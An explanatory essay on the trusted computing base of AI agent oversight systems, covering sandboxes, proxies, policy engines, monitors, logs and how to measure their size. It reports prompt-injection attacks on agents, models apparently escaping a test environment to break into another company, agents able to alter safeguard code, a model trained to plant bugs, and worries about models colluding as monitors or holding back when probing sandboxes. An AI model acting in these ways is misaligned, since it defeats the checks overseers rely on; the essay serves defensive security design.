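# The size of the trusted computing base and the auditability of AI monitoring and enforcement systems

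## What is a trusted computing base?

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, firmware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a stated security claim to hold. The term comes from American military computing. G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, used it in the title of a 1979 specification, and the Department of Defense built its rating scheme for secure computers around it in the 1980s. Engineers who build AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, have since adopted the term. They cannot be sure what the model will do, so they surround it with software that monitors it, records its actions and limits them, and they need to know how much of that software they are relying on.

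A company might use a coding agent to work on its software. The agent writes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and runs them inside a sandbox, here a virtual machine that holds a copy of the code and little else. The sandbox can reach the internet only through a network proxy, which forwards or drops each outgoing request. For each request, the proxy consults a policy engine, which applies explicit rules and allows only destinations on an approved list, here the company's code server and two public package libraries. A learned monitor, which is a second trained model, reads the agent's commands and requests and alerts an engineer when they look harmful. A log stores each request and the decision on it. Together, the sandbox, proxy, policy engine, monitor and log make up the oversight system.

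Working systems look much like this. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs unmodified coding agents in a small virtual machine and sends their network traffic through a proxy. It applies a written policy to most actions and leaves the doubtful ones to a language model or a human.

### The failure test

Any of these parts belongs to the trusted computing base if the claim could be false when that part fails in the worst possible way, through a bug, a wrong setting or an attacker who has taken it over. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) draws the same line, between the hardware and software "that security depends on" and a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". A failure outside the base may still cause the system to deny access that it should have granted, but never to grant access that it should have denied.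 For example, if one of the package libraries goes down, the coding agent's work may stop, but no request goes anywhere forbidden.

The test can only be applied to a specific claim. Suppose the company claims that no request from the sandbox reaches a destination off the approved list. The trusted computing base for this claim includes the virtual machine and the host computer beneath it, since a flaw in either might open another way out. It also includes the proxy, the policy engine and the approved list itself. The log is not included, because losing every entry would not change where requests can go. The learned monitor is not included either, because in this set-up it can raise an alarm but cannot overrule the policy engine.

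Now suppose the claim is that the log holds a true entry for every request that left the sandbox last month. The virtual machine, the host and the proxy are in the base again, because a request that bypassed the proxy would leave no entry. The log's code and storage are now in the base too. The policy engine is not, provided that it runs where it cannot write to the log. If it wrongly allows a request, the log still holds a true entry for that request. The two bases overlap but neither contains the other, so the trusted computing base of the company's agent platform can be identified only for a particular claim.

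The contents of a trusted computing base depend on the security policy, as Lampson shows with an office network in *Computer Security in the Real World*. If the policy says only that the machines may browse the web and that nothing may come in, the base is the firewall. If the policy also forbids running downloaded programs, the base also includes the browser and its settings. This assumes that nothing else on the machines can download software, and Lampson notes that enforcing that assumption would greatly expand the base of any standard operating system he knows. He concedes that it is generally not easy to work out what the base for a given policy contains. In systems for AI agents, the base likewise depends on what the system claims to guarantee. Hempel and colleagues' central claim is confinement, meaning that nothing the agent does takes effect outside the virtual machine until the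 monitor has released it. That claim depends on the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. *BenchShield* (2026) makes claims about whether an agent under evaluation has interfered with its own scoring, so its base includes a component that records evidence and one that draws conclusions from it.

Lampson's base includes "setup information", such as the company's approved list. One careless line in that list defeats the company's first claim even if every program works as intended. Lampson expects such settings to be wrong more often than not, because less skilled people usually make them and because they differ at every installation, whereas programmers write the code once. Even correct enforcement cannot make up for a flawed policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that the policy faithfully expresses what the user wants, and *Agenra* (2026), which describes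 a monitor for agents' tool calls, concedes that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. If the company puts a public file-sharing site on its approved list, the oversight system will let the agent upload the company's code there, and the claim about destinations will remain true.

### Where the demand for smallness comes from

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms could keep outsiders away from the machine but could not protect it from a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed countering this threat with a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be "tamper proof",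 must "always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with some assurance that these are complete.

The third requirement is why size matters. Anderson reasoned that if nobody can establish that the monitor works correctly in all cases, nobody has a basis for certifying the system, however good its design. He applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system ran in a privileged state that suspended this check, and user programs called on the operating system constantly, so the check was not always invoked. If the whole operating system was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system also failed to resist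 tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

Anderson thought such break-in exercises were poor evidence of security. They can expose flaws, but a team's failure to break in shows very little, since another team might have succeeded. Every attempt he knew of had succeeded. He also recognized that the trusted computing base includes the tools used to produce it. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, could insert a hidden entrance into a monitor whose source code is faultless, so he wanted either compilers to be certified or their output to be checked independently.

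The best-known statement of the demand for smallness is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first of its eight design principles, economy of mechanism, is to "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Saltzer and Schroeder knew that this advice applies to all engineering, but they had a reason specific to security. Users notice and report ordinary bugs, but normal use doesn't reveal a bug that opens a forbidden path, because normal users don't try forbidden paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the software line by line, which is practicable only if there are not too many lines. In the running example, a proxy that wrongly forwarded requests to one obscure kind of address might serve the company for years without a complaint.

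The Department of Defense turned these ideas into a standard. Its criteria for trusted computer systems are known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. According to the National Computer Security Center, which evaluated products against the criteria, they first appeared on 15 August 1983, and the department adopted them with a few changes as a formal standard in December 1985. That version defines the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that together enforce a security policy (Department of Defense, 1985). This definition is narrower than Lampson's in one respect, since it excludes settings, which administrators must enter correctly.

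The definition does not require the base to be small. The criteria apply the term to whatever enforces the policy, whether a compact kernel or the entire computer, so that they can cover commercial systems too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement. They rate systems in seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. From class B3 upward, the base must be small enough to analyse and test, and its designers must leave out code that is not essential to enforcing the policy. Where a manufacturer has added security to a finished product, the base tends to spread over most of the system. Evaluators can then only test it, and because no test of anything so complex is exhaustive, the criteria confine such products to the lower classes. The department also softened Anderson's wording slightly. It took his third requirement to mean that the base must be organised simply enough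 to analyse, which is not quite the same as being short.

### Trusted, trustworthy and audited

A component is trusted if somebody relies on it, and trustworthy if there is evidence that the reliance is justified. If the company's engineers download a proxy whose code none of them has read and put it between the sandbox and the internet, the proxy is trusted from that moment, but it may not be trustworthy. Engineers try to have fewer trusted components because any component they rely on may turn out not to be trustworthy.

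*Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a kernel that records what AI agents do, and openly lists as its first assumption that the kernel's code correctly implements the design. The paper supports this assumption by noting that the kernel is written in Rust, which prevents several kinds of memory error, but it leaves machine-checked proof to future work. PunkGo's users would therefore be trusting the kernel completely with only partial evidence so far that it is correct.

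"Audit" also has two senses, which are easily confused. A code audit examines whether the oversight system is built correctly. An auditor of the coding agent's sandbox would read the source code of the proxy and the policy engine, review the settings, and look for any way a request could get past them. Saltzer and Schroeder called this certifying, which they defined as checking a protection mechanism's "accuracy, correctness, and completeness". An auditor from outside the company would also need to know that the code she read is the code that runs. Attestation, a signed hardware report of the loaded code, can help to show this.

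In a record audit, the auditor reads the oversight system's records, such as last month's log, to find out what the agent did. The Orange Book uses "audit" in this sense. It defines an audit trail as a set of records that lets a reader trace events forwards and backwards, and from class C2 upward it requires the trusted computing base to create that trail and protect it against alteration. Each entry must give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether the event succeeded.

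A record audit depends on a code audit. If the logging code drops entries, a log with no suspicious requests doesn't show that none were made, and an auditor can't detect the fault from the log alone. A code audit doesn't depend on the records in this way, but even a perfect one wouldn't tell the company what its agent did on a given day.

### Why the model stays outside the base

The agent's own model fails Anderson's third requirement badly. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by a training process, and no engineer can read them to work out which command the model will issue when it opens a particular file. Tests cover only a few of a practically endless number of situations, which is the weakness Anderson saw in the break-in teams. As Hempel and colleagues note, anything that an agent reads may also contain instructions that an attacker has planted, and language models do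 not reliably tell instructions from data. A model that has behaved well may therefore misbehave after reading one sentence in a piece of documentation.

Designers respond by making claims that do not depend on the model. *Right to History* puts agents outside its base on the grounds that they are non-deterministic and cannot be formally verified. Its design relies on the kernel's record of the agent's behaviour and assumes nothing about the behaviour itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) moves trust from the model to a "small, auditable TCB" and bars language models from all five of its components, which are a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and an append-only log. Hempel and colleagues assume the worst case for confinement, in which the agent is fully hostile and may try anything.

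*SoK* (2026), a survey of how attackers can reach AI agents, draws the boundary differently. It defines the base as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security, and its list begins with the model's weights (the numbers just mentioned) and system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Yet it also treats the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs checking before it runs. The failure test reconciles these two positions. The weights are in the base for the claim that the agent does what its user asked, because a corrupted model can falsify that claim, but not for the claim that no request reaches an unapproved destination. The survey's list does show that some of the claims people most want to make about an agent have a base that nobody can audit by reading.

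Keeping the model outside the trusted computing base narrows the claims that can be made. Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorization, the decision about which of the agent's actions the monitor should release. They argue from the design that confinement holds, given their assumptions about the host, the monitor and the channels between them. Authorization depends partly on the judgement of a language model that attackers may also mislead, so they measure it rather than guarantee it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to turn an agent against its user, their system cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The remaining attacks do not count against confinement, because the harmful actions went through the monitor, which released them.

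## Which parts of an AI oversight system have to be trusted?

Engineers can use the failure test to find the trusted computing base of a working system. They first state the claim, then trace the model's output along two paths, one to its effect in the world and one to the log, and list every component on the way. They apply the failure test to each component. Then they add anything that could modify a component already in the base, and repeat this step until they find nothing new.

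### From the claim to the list of parts

If the claim is about the wrong thing, the trusted base will protect the wrong thing, however precise the claim is. A chapter on sandboxes from AI Engineer advises designers to write down which assets they want to protect, which effects they will permit, and what they trust. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a permitted effect put the assets at risk. Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on a user's files, ran inside a virtual machine and sent its traffic through a proxy that allowed only approved destinations. These had to include Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot work without them. A third party reported that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on those servers.

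Anthropic's engineers responded by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes a request to those servers only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The trusted base for the claim that a user's files stay out of strangers' accounts now includes the token and the second proxy. By the failure test, it also includes the virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, because the kernel could interfere with any program running on top of it.

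In the coding-agent example, the path starts with text from the model. The harness, a program around the model, extracts a shell command from the text, and the virtual machine's kernel runs it. If the command makes a network request, the hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart, hands the request to the host computer's kernel, which passes it to the proxy. The proxy carries out the policy engine's decision and sends an entry to the log collector, which writes it to storage. The sandbox runtime is easy to miss because it does its work before any request exists, when it starts the virtual machine and attaches the machine's folders and network connection.

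Neither of the company's two claims depends on the virtual machine's own kernel. Even if the agent took over that kernel completely, its requests would still reach the proxy, because the routing and the proxy sit outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's engineers make the same distinction in Cowork. Of its six main isolation mechanisms, only the two that operate outside the virtual machine's kernel would still work if an agent gained full control of that kernel.

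The base also includes parts that never handle a request but can modify the parts already in it. An administrator can edit the approved list. The update channel can replace the proxy, the compiler can alter it, and the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, runs beneath everything else. Formally, let B₀ be the set of parts that the failure test puts in the base, and let Bₙ₊₁ be Bₙ together with everything that could modify a member of Bₙ in a way that makes the claim false. The base is the set Bₙ at which the sequence stops growing.

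This step would have exposed several flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of vulnerabilities in it, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read settings from the folder as it started, and those settings could include commands to run. Anyone who could add a file to the project could therefore change part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic fixed this by not reading such settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

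The search has no natural end, because the compiler depends on whoever compiled it and the chips depend on whoever made them. In practice, engineers stop at parts they can neither inspect nor replace, and they should record those as assumptions. The table below shows the result for the company's two claims, assuming that the proxy, the policy engine and the log collector run as separate programs on the host and none of them can alter the others.

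| Component | Needed for "no request reaches an unapproved destination"? | Needed for "the log holds a true entry for every request"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and kernel inside the virtual machine | No | No | Requests still arrive at the proxy if the agent controls both |
| Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | A flaw could open a way around the proxy |
| Host kernel | Yes | Yes | It routes the traffic and runs the proxy and log collector |
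| Sandbox runtime | Yes | Yes | A wrong setting could give the virtual machine a second exit |
| Proxy | Yes | Yes | It forwards requests and creates the entries |
| Policy engine | Yes | No | The log truthfully records even a wrong decision |
| Policy file (the approved list) | Yes | No | As for the policy engine |
| Administrative credentials | Yes | Yes | Their holder can change the list, the routing or the log |
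| The agent's key to the code server | No | No | A thief could misuse the code server, but both claims would stay true |
| Log collector and storage | No | Yes | Lost entries do not change where requests go |
| Update channel | Yes | Yes | It can replace any program on the host |
| Compiler | Yes | Yes | It can produce a faulty proxy from sound source code |
| Firmware | Yes | Yes | It runs beneath the host kernel |
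| Administrators | Yes | Yes | They control most of the parts above |
| Learned monitor | No | No | It can raise an alarm but cannot block a request or edit the log |

Nine of these parts belong to both bases, and much of this shared portion is ordinary infrastructure that the company did not write. The negative entries depend on the separation between programs, because whether a component has to be trusted depends on its privileges as much as its purpose. If the log collector ran with administrator rights on the host, a flaw in it could change the routing, and the collector would then belong to the base for the first claim.

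The failure test checks parts one at a time, so it can miss parts that back each other up. Suppose the company adds a firewall that enforces the same approved list as the proxy. Neither the proxy nor the firewall could then make the first claim false by failing alone, so the test would leave both out of the base, even though the claim would be false if both failed together. The two belong in the base as a pair, and anything they share, such as the list, belongs there individually.

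From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the classifiers that block dangerous biological content were off, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a single setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers flagged, so Anthropic lacked the logs that might have revealed the missing filter. It could review the period afterwards only because it still had raw transcripts, which the setting did not control. A model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 that did not come from deliberate testing.

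### The boundaries that designers declare

Several recent agent designs list their trusted parts. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe a software layer above an ordinary operating system. This layer treats a model's output as a proposal that must pass fixed checks before it takes effect. Their trusted computing base consists of the policy engine, the pipeline that validates an agent's permissions, the layer that mediates its tool calls, the sandbox controls, the audit subsystem and the mechanisms that manage state. It excludes language models, retrieval models, summarizers and classifiers because they may be wrong or influenced by an attacker.

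The failure test gives a longer list of trusted components than Sharma and Shah's. They require operating-system and network controls, rather than convention, to force every tool call through the mediation layer. A faulty kernel could therefore let an action take effect without a decision to allow it, which they claim cannot happen. Their list omits the kernel, along with the firmware, compiler, update channel and administrators.

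Their treatment of classifiers is more debatable. They admit that some policies, such as rules about sensitive data, may need a classifier's judgement, but argue that enforcing its decision is still deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outcome. This does keep the classifier out of the trusted computing base for the claim that every action has a recorded decision behind it. But the classifier is in the base for the claim that no customer data leaves the company, because the rest of the system will reliably release any customer data the classifier mislabels as safe. Determinism makes a component easier to audit, but doesn't determine whether the component has to be trusted.

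*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the failure test, because it counts configuration and approvers as well as code. Its monitor keeps a label L = (R, t) on the data an agent has read, where R is the set of people who may see the data and t is the data's trust level. When the agent combines data labelled (R, t) with data labelled (R′, t′), the result gets the label (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), so reading more data can only narrow what the agent may do. Each tool has a contract that declares the label d of its result. Before a call, the monitor combines L with d and checks whether the combined label permits the call's effect.

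One of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single step. A monitor that checked only L would allow this, because the agent has not yet read anything confidential. APPA's monitor blocks it, because the tool's contract lists what the tool will read. If the contract omitted the ledger, the monitor would allow the email, and its second check, on the tool's actual result, would come too late. The researchers are therefore right to include the contracts in the trusted computing base. They observed no successful attack in 1,320 test episodes with APPA's protections on, but they assume the contracts are accurate, and a company that adopted the system would have to write its own contracts.

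APPA's declared base also includes the authorities that may grant exceptions. An authority may be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model, so the base can include a model. The design limits the damage from a bad approval by restricting what each authority may approve in a written mandate and by making each approval valid for exactly one call. Showing that no release exceeds a mandate doesn't require trusting the second model's judgement, but showing that the company would have agreed to every release does.

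The list still omits the machine the monitor runs on and the network controls that stop an agent from bypassing the monitor. It also excludes the responses of unvetted outside tools from the trusted base, which is not quite right for claims about history. For example, to support the claim that no customer receives the same refund twice, the monitor relies on the refund tool to report success. If a refund goes through without a clear report, it will be missing from the record of completed effects. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that such claims hold only if someone reconciles the record with the outside system or the tool itself rejects duplicates.

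Hempel and colleagues, by contrast, name the host computer in their assumptions. A research paper can understandably omit it, since every design needs a kernel and listing it does not distinguish one design from another. A company that deploys the design has to include it, because the company will depend on a specific kernel, its settings and the people in charge of it.

### Grading the trust in each part

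Once the company knows which components it relies on, it can assess how well founded that reliance is by asking who wrote each one, who can change it, and what evidence there is that it works.

Anthropic's experience suggests that it matters a good deal who wrote a component. Across its products, the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and container software held up, while its own approved-list proxy failed. Its engineers attribute this to the years of attacks that the standard components have survived. This is one company's account of a small number of incidents, and widely used hypervisors have had serious flaws too. Still, it implies that the company in the running example should examine its proxy, policy engine and settings first, because few outsiders have ever tried to break them.

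A component's supplier, an administrator or the person at the keyboard may be able to change it. A locally installed tool stays at the version its owner reviewed, whereas the operator of a remote tool can alter it at any time after approval. Granting exceptions is another form of this power. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user or a persuasive planted instruction can cause a command to run unconfined. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could make an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs.

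The assessment should also include the people who approve an AI's actions. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. If a system is supposed to do nothing risky without the user's informed consent, the user's attention is a weak part of its trusted base.

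The Common Criteria is the most established scheme for grading the evidence that a component works. It is an international standard that succeeded the Orange Book and its European and Canadian counterparts. A vendor writes a security target, a document stating what its product protects, against which threats, and on what assumptions. An independent laboratory examines the product against that document, and a national authority issues a certificate. The standard defines seven packages of requirements, the evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the security functions behave as described. From EAL4 up, the evaluators also receive source code. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product. EAL6 also requires the security-relevant code to be minimally complex, as Anderson had required,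 and EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical presentation of the design.

A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) means that the evaluators examined more, not that the product protects against more threats. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, against requirements based on the assumption that users were well managed and had no hostile intent. Anyone confining an AI agent has to assume nearly the opposite. A certificate also covers only a named version in a specified configuration. Anthropic could not have learned from one that somebody had left a setting in the wrong position. A later update is not covered unless the vendor has the new version assessed.

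The mechanism itself can be graded separately from the evidence. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which appeared in 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, the filesystem, the network, credentials, control over actions, and observability. Each layer gets a strength score:

- **0:** there is no enforcement.
- **1:** enforcement depends on cooperation, so the confined program can ignore it.
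- **2:** software enforces the limit, and the program cannot get past it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** the operating system's kernel enforces the limit and nobody can lift it once it is in place.
- **4:** the thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

The company's proxy would score 2 for the network, while a virtual machine with no network device would score 4. E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for compute isolation but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any secrets in the sandbox. georgebuilds says the common combination of a strong virtual machine, an open network and exposed credentials gives a false sense of security.

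A strength score rates how hard a limit would be to bypass, assuming the software works as designed. The evidence behind the scores is also limited so far. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, notes that nearly all the entries for the first 26 products come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The chief executive also tried to score the test environment from which two OpenAI models had escaped before breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public accounts gave too little detail to score most layers. The network seemed to be a 2 because a proxy was the only permitted exit, but the models had used a previously unknown flaw in that proxy to run code on it.

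Another weakness of the taxonomy is how it combines products. It takes the higher score at each layer, so adding a product never lowers the total, even though it can enlarge the trusted computing base. If the company buys a separate tool to keep secrets away from its agent, the credentials score may rise from 1 to 2 or more, but the new tool now handles every secret, and its vendor, update channel and administrators need grading too. The Common Criteria would at least require someone to describe and examine the tool.

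### When the model helps to write its own oversight

The coding agent in the running example works on the company's software. If it edits the proxy's source code or the approved list, the model can modify the trusted computing base and so has to be counted as part of it, even though the company designed its claims to exclude the model.

AI developers are already close to this situation. *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which Webull quotes, attributes a "large majority" of the code merged into production to Claude. Neither figure shows how much of Anthropic's monitoring and sandboxing code its models wrote. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal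 coding agents can inspect the code of safeguards and in some cases could try to alter it. A model reviews their sessions afterwards and refers suspicious ones to people.

Anderson proposed two remedies for compilers, which were to certify them or to check their output independently. Only the second works for a language model, because nobody can certify one by reading it. The reviewers who check the output are then part of the trusted computing base, and so is the model that wrote the code, unless the check catches every harmful change.

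According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These hold the large majority of the nontrivial code for model development and infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that certain security rules still hold, for instance that two particular machines cannot communicate.

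Such tests are valuable because their results don't depend on who wrote the code, provided that the model didn't also write the tests. The Claude reviewer adds less assurance than an unrelated model would, because it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code or, in the worst case, cooperate with it. Anthropic ran small experiments to see whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. It adds that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that a model did most of the grading.

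The update lists hidden weaknesses in code, planted to help later models, as one of six routes to serious harm. Anthropic argues, in part, that a model would need great skill or many attempts to succeed this way, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough to prevent significant harm. This argument is persuasive for a large codebase, where most flaws would have no serious effect, but less persuasive for a short program like the company's proxy, where a single well-placed error could defeat the claim.

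A developer also cannot rely on vetting the model that wrote the code instead of the code itself. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which examines a model for harmful tendencies, did not detect the problem, but its monitoring of the model's behaviour did.

Anthropic also uses Mythos Preview to search for weaknesses in its sandboxes. Anthropic expects the model would be somewhat likely to fail to break out of them, unless it consistently held back in these searches. The evidence that the sandboxes are secure therefore depends partly on the model's honesty, but a sandbox is meant to work even if the model is dishonest. A search by people or by another developer's model would not depend on Mythos Preview's honesty, though it might find fewer weaknesses.

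## How is the size of the trusted base measured?

The company's claim that no request reaches an unapproved destination depends on eleven of the parts in its table, but a list of parts gives little idea of how much there is to trust. The host kernel and the approved list each take up one row, although the kernel has millions of lines of code and the list has three entries. Engineers can measure size by lines of source code, bytes of compiled code, the code that the untrusted side can reach, the operations it may request, the settings that could undo the claim, or the parties behind the components. Which of two designs is smaller can depend on the measure.

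### Lines of source code

Most published sizes are counts of source lines. A physical line is a line of text in a file, while a logical line is one complete statement. Reformatting a program changes the physical count but not the logical count. Most tools nevertheless count physical lines, usually without blank lines and comments, because counting statements requires a separate rule for each programming language.

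Line counts for the Linux kernel vary widely with the counting rule. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk) counted about 43.2 million lines in a test version of the kernel, including every file in the project. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026) counted 19.2 million in the slightly older Linux 6.19, including only C code and excluding blank lines and comments.

No machine runs all the code in either total. Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* reports that more than half of the source is drivers for particular devices. About 4.5 million lines are specific to particular processor families, and fewer than half a million of those are for x86, the family found in most servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025). In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) ran Linux 5.4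 on one server under a coverage tool, which records the lines a program executes. Their total for the kernel was 806,318 lines. A company that relies on Linux could therefore correctly report figures that differ more than fiftyfold, depending on what it counted.

Tests, generated code and dependencies also make size harder to measure. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe a virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote for its cloud, a program that sets up each virtual machine and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. They put Firecracker at about 50,000 lines of Rust, 96% fewer than QEMU, a general-purpose program with over 1.4 million.

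The 50,000 lines include automated tests, which the isolation doesn't depend on, and generated connecting code. But Firecracker also needs KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which has another 120,000 lines, and the rest of the host kernel. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux makes Firecracker's trusted base larger. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* repeats the 50,000 and 96% figures without mentioning the tests or the generated code.

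In a small system, libraries can make up most of the trusted code. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) describes a framework for writing protected code in Haskell for small Arm chips. The framework's own code is 4,548 lines. The library modules it loads, directly or indirectly, total 13,258 lines, although the compiler discards unused definitions. The paper acknowledges that security also depends on the C compiler, C library, linker and assembler, but omits them from its table to keep the presentation simple.

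### Compiled size

Measuring the compiled program resolves some of these questions automatically. The total excludes code that the compiler left out and includes any library built into the program. *A Reliable and Practical Approach to Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (2018) counts executable instructions because a count of source lines includes code that never gets compiled.

File size depends on the compiler, though. Optimizing for speed may make the program larger, because the compiler may copy a short function into every place that calls it. Debugging information and tables of data also take up bytes without adding instructions. A company that compares two proxies by file size needs to compile both with equivalent settings and strip the debugging information first.

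Compiled size also includes code that the agent cannot run. For example, a sound card driver may take up memory on the host even though the agent cannot reach it from the sandbox.

### Code within reach of the untrusted side

Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (2013), gave a formal definition of the code within an attacker's reach. They start from a call graph, which has a node for each function in the program and an arrow from each function to every function that it calls. Let F be the set of functions. The attacker can call the entry functions E ⊆ F directly and cannot get past the barrier functions X ⊆ F, such as those that check for administrator rights. The attack surface is every function outside X that some path of calls from E reaches without passing through X. Its size is

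AS(μ) = Σ μ(f), summed over every function f in the attack surface.

Here μ(f) may be the number of lines in f, the number of independent paths through it, or a binary value that is 1 if developers have fixed a publicly recorded vulnerability in f and 0 if not.

The measured size of the trusted base depends on the attacker. Kurmus and colleagues considered two. The first might exploit a fault anywhere in the running kernel, which gives roughly the usual count of the trusted base. The second controls an unprivileged program and wants to break out of it. A container is a group of programs that share the host's kernel but see only part of the system, and a coding agent running in one is in the second attacker's position.

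Their experiment measured how much of a standard kernel a single job needs. They ran a web server on Ubuntu 12.04, a version of Linux, and recorded which kernel functions ran while it started up and handled requests. Software then generated a kernel configuration with only the features those functions needed. The resulting kernel ran the web server about as fast as Ubuntu's standard kernel and passed the same stability check.

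| Measure | Ubuntu's kernel | Kernel for the web server | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled kernel and loadable modules | 72.9 MB | 6.4 MB | 91% |
| Source files compiled | 8,670 | 1,121 | 87% |
| Source lines, whole kernel | 6,080,858 | 895,513 | 85% |
| Source lines within reach of an unprivileged program | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 82% |
| Functions with a past vulnerability, whole kernel | 848 | 338 | 60% |

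In Ubuntu's kernel, an unprivileged program could reach about 40% of the lines. The table also shows that vulnerabilities are not spread evenly, since the smaller kernel kept 15% of the lines but 40% of the functions with a recorded vulnerability. Kurmus and colleagues suspect this is partly because people test and audit heavily used code more often, so they find more of its flaws. If so, counting past vulnerabilities understates the benefit of removing rarely used code, but removing 85% of the lines still doesn't necessarily remove 85% of the flaws.

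They also tried a measure that accounts for how functions connect, μᵀLμ, where L is the Laplacian matrix of the call graph with edge directions ignored. It equals the sum of (μ(f) − μ(g))² over every pair of functions f and g linked by a call. This measure gives extra weight to a long function surrounded by short ones, but a program whose functions all had the same length would score zero, however large it was. The plain sum is easier to interpret.

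Measuring reachable code can also understate the attack surface. Linux often determines which function to call only while it is running, so Kurmus and colleagues had to combine two analysis tools to build their graph, and any call missing from it would make the surface look smaller than it is. They also assumed that the barriers hold, but a flaw in the code that checks for administrator rights would make everything behind it reachable.

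Code that the agent can't reach can also be in the trusted base. If a fault in the host's network driver sent packets to the wrong address, the company's claim would be false even though the agent had done nothing to trigger it. The amount of reachable code measures how exposed the base is to the agent, whereas the failure test also covers accidents.

### The width of the interface

A simpler way to measure exposure is to count the operations that the untrusted side may request. For a Linux program, these are mainly system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open a file or send data. Linux has more than 350 system calls, and a filter can restrict each program to the ones it needs.

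Published counts of the system calls that Firecracker's filter allows range from 24 to 55. Agache and colleagues give 24, most likely for version 0.20. Anjali and colleagues give 36 for version 0.19.1, but the two versions are nearly the same, so the teams may have counted different filters. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, read the filter from a running copy of version 1.14.1 and found 55. They also recorded the calls Firecracker made during two test workloads, and it used only 13. The count of 55 is the relevant one for security because a compromised Firecracker could make any call the filter allows.

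Counting system calls treats them all as equal, but a single call can carry many different commands. Firecracker permits ioctl, a call that passes commands to devices, and the filter described by Agache and colleagues allows 30 different commands through it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an agent's virtual machine has only two external devices, one for files and one for network connections. A count of two understates the size of this interface, because every file operation and every message passes through it.

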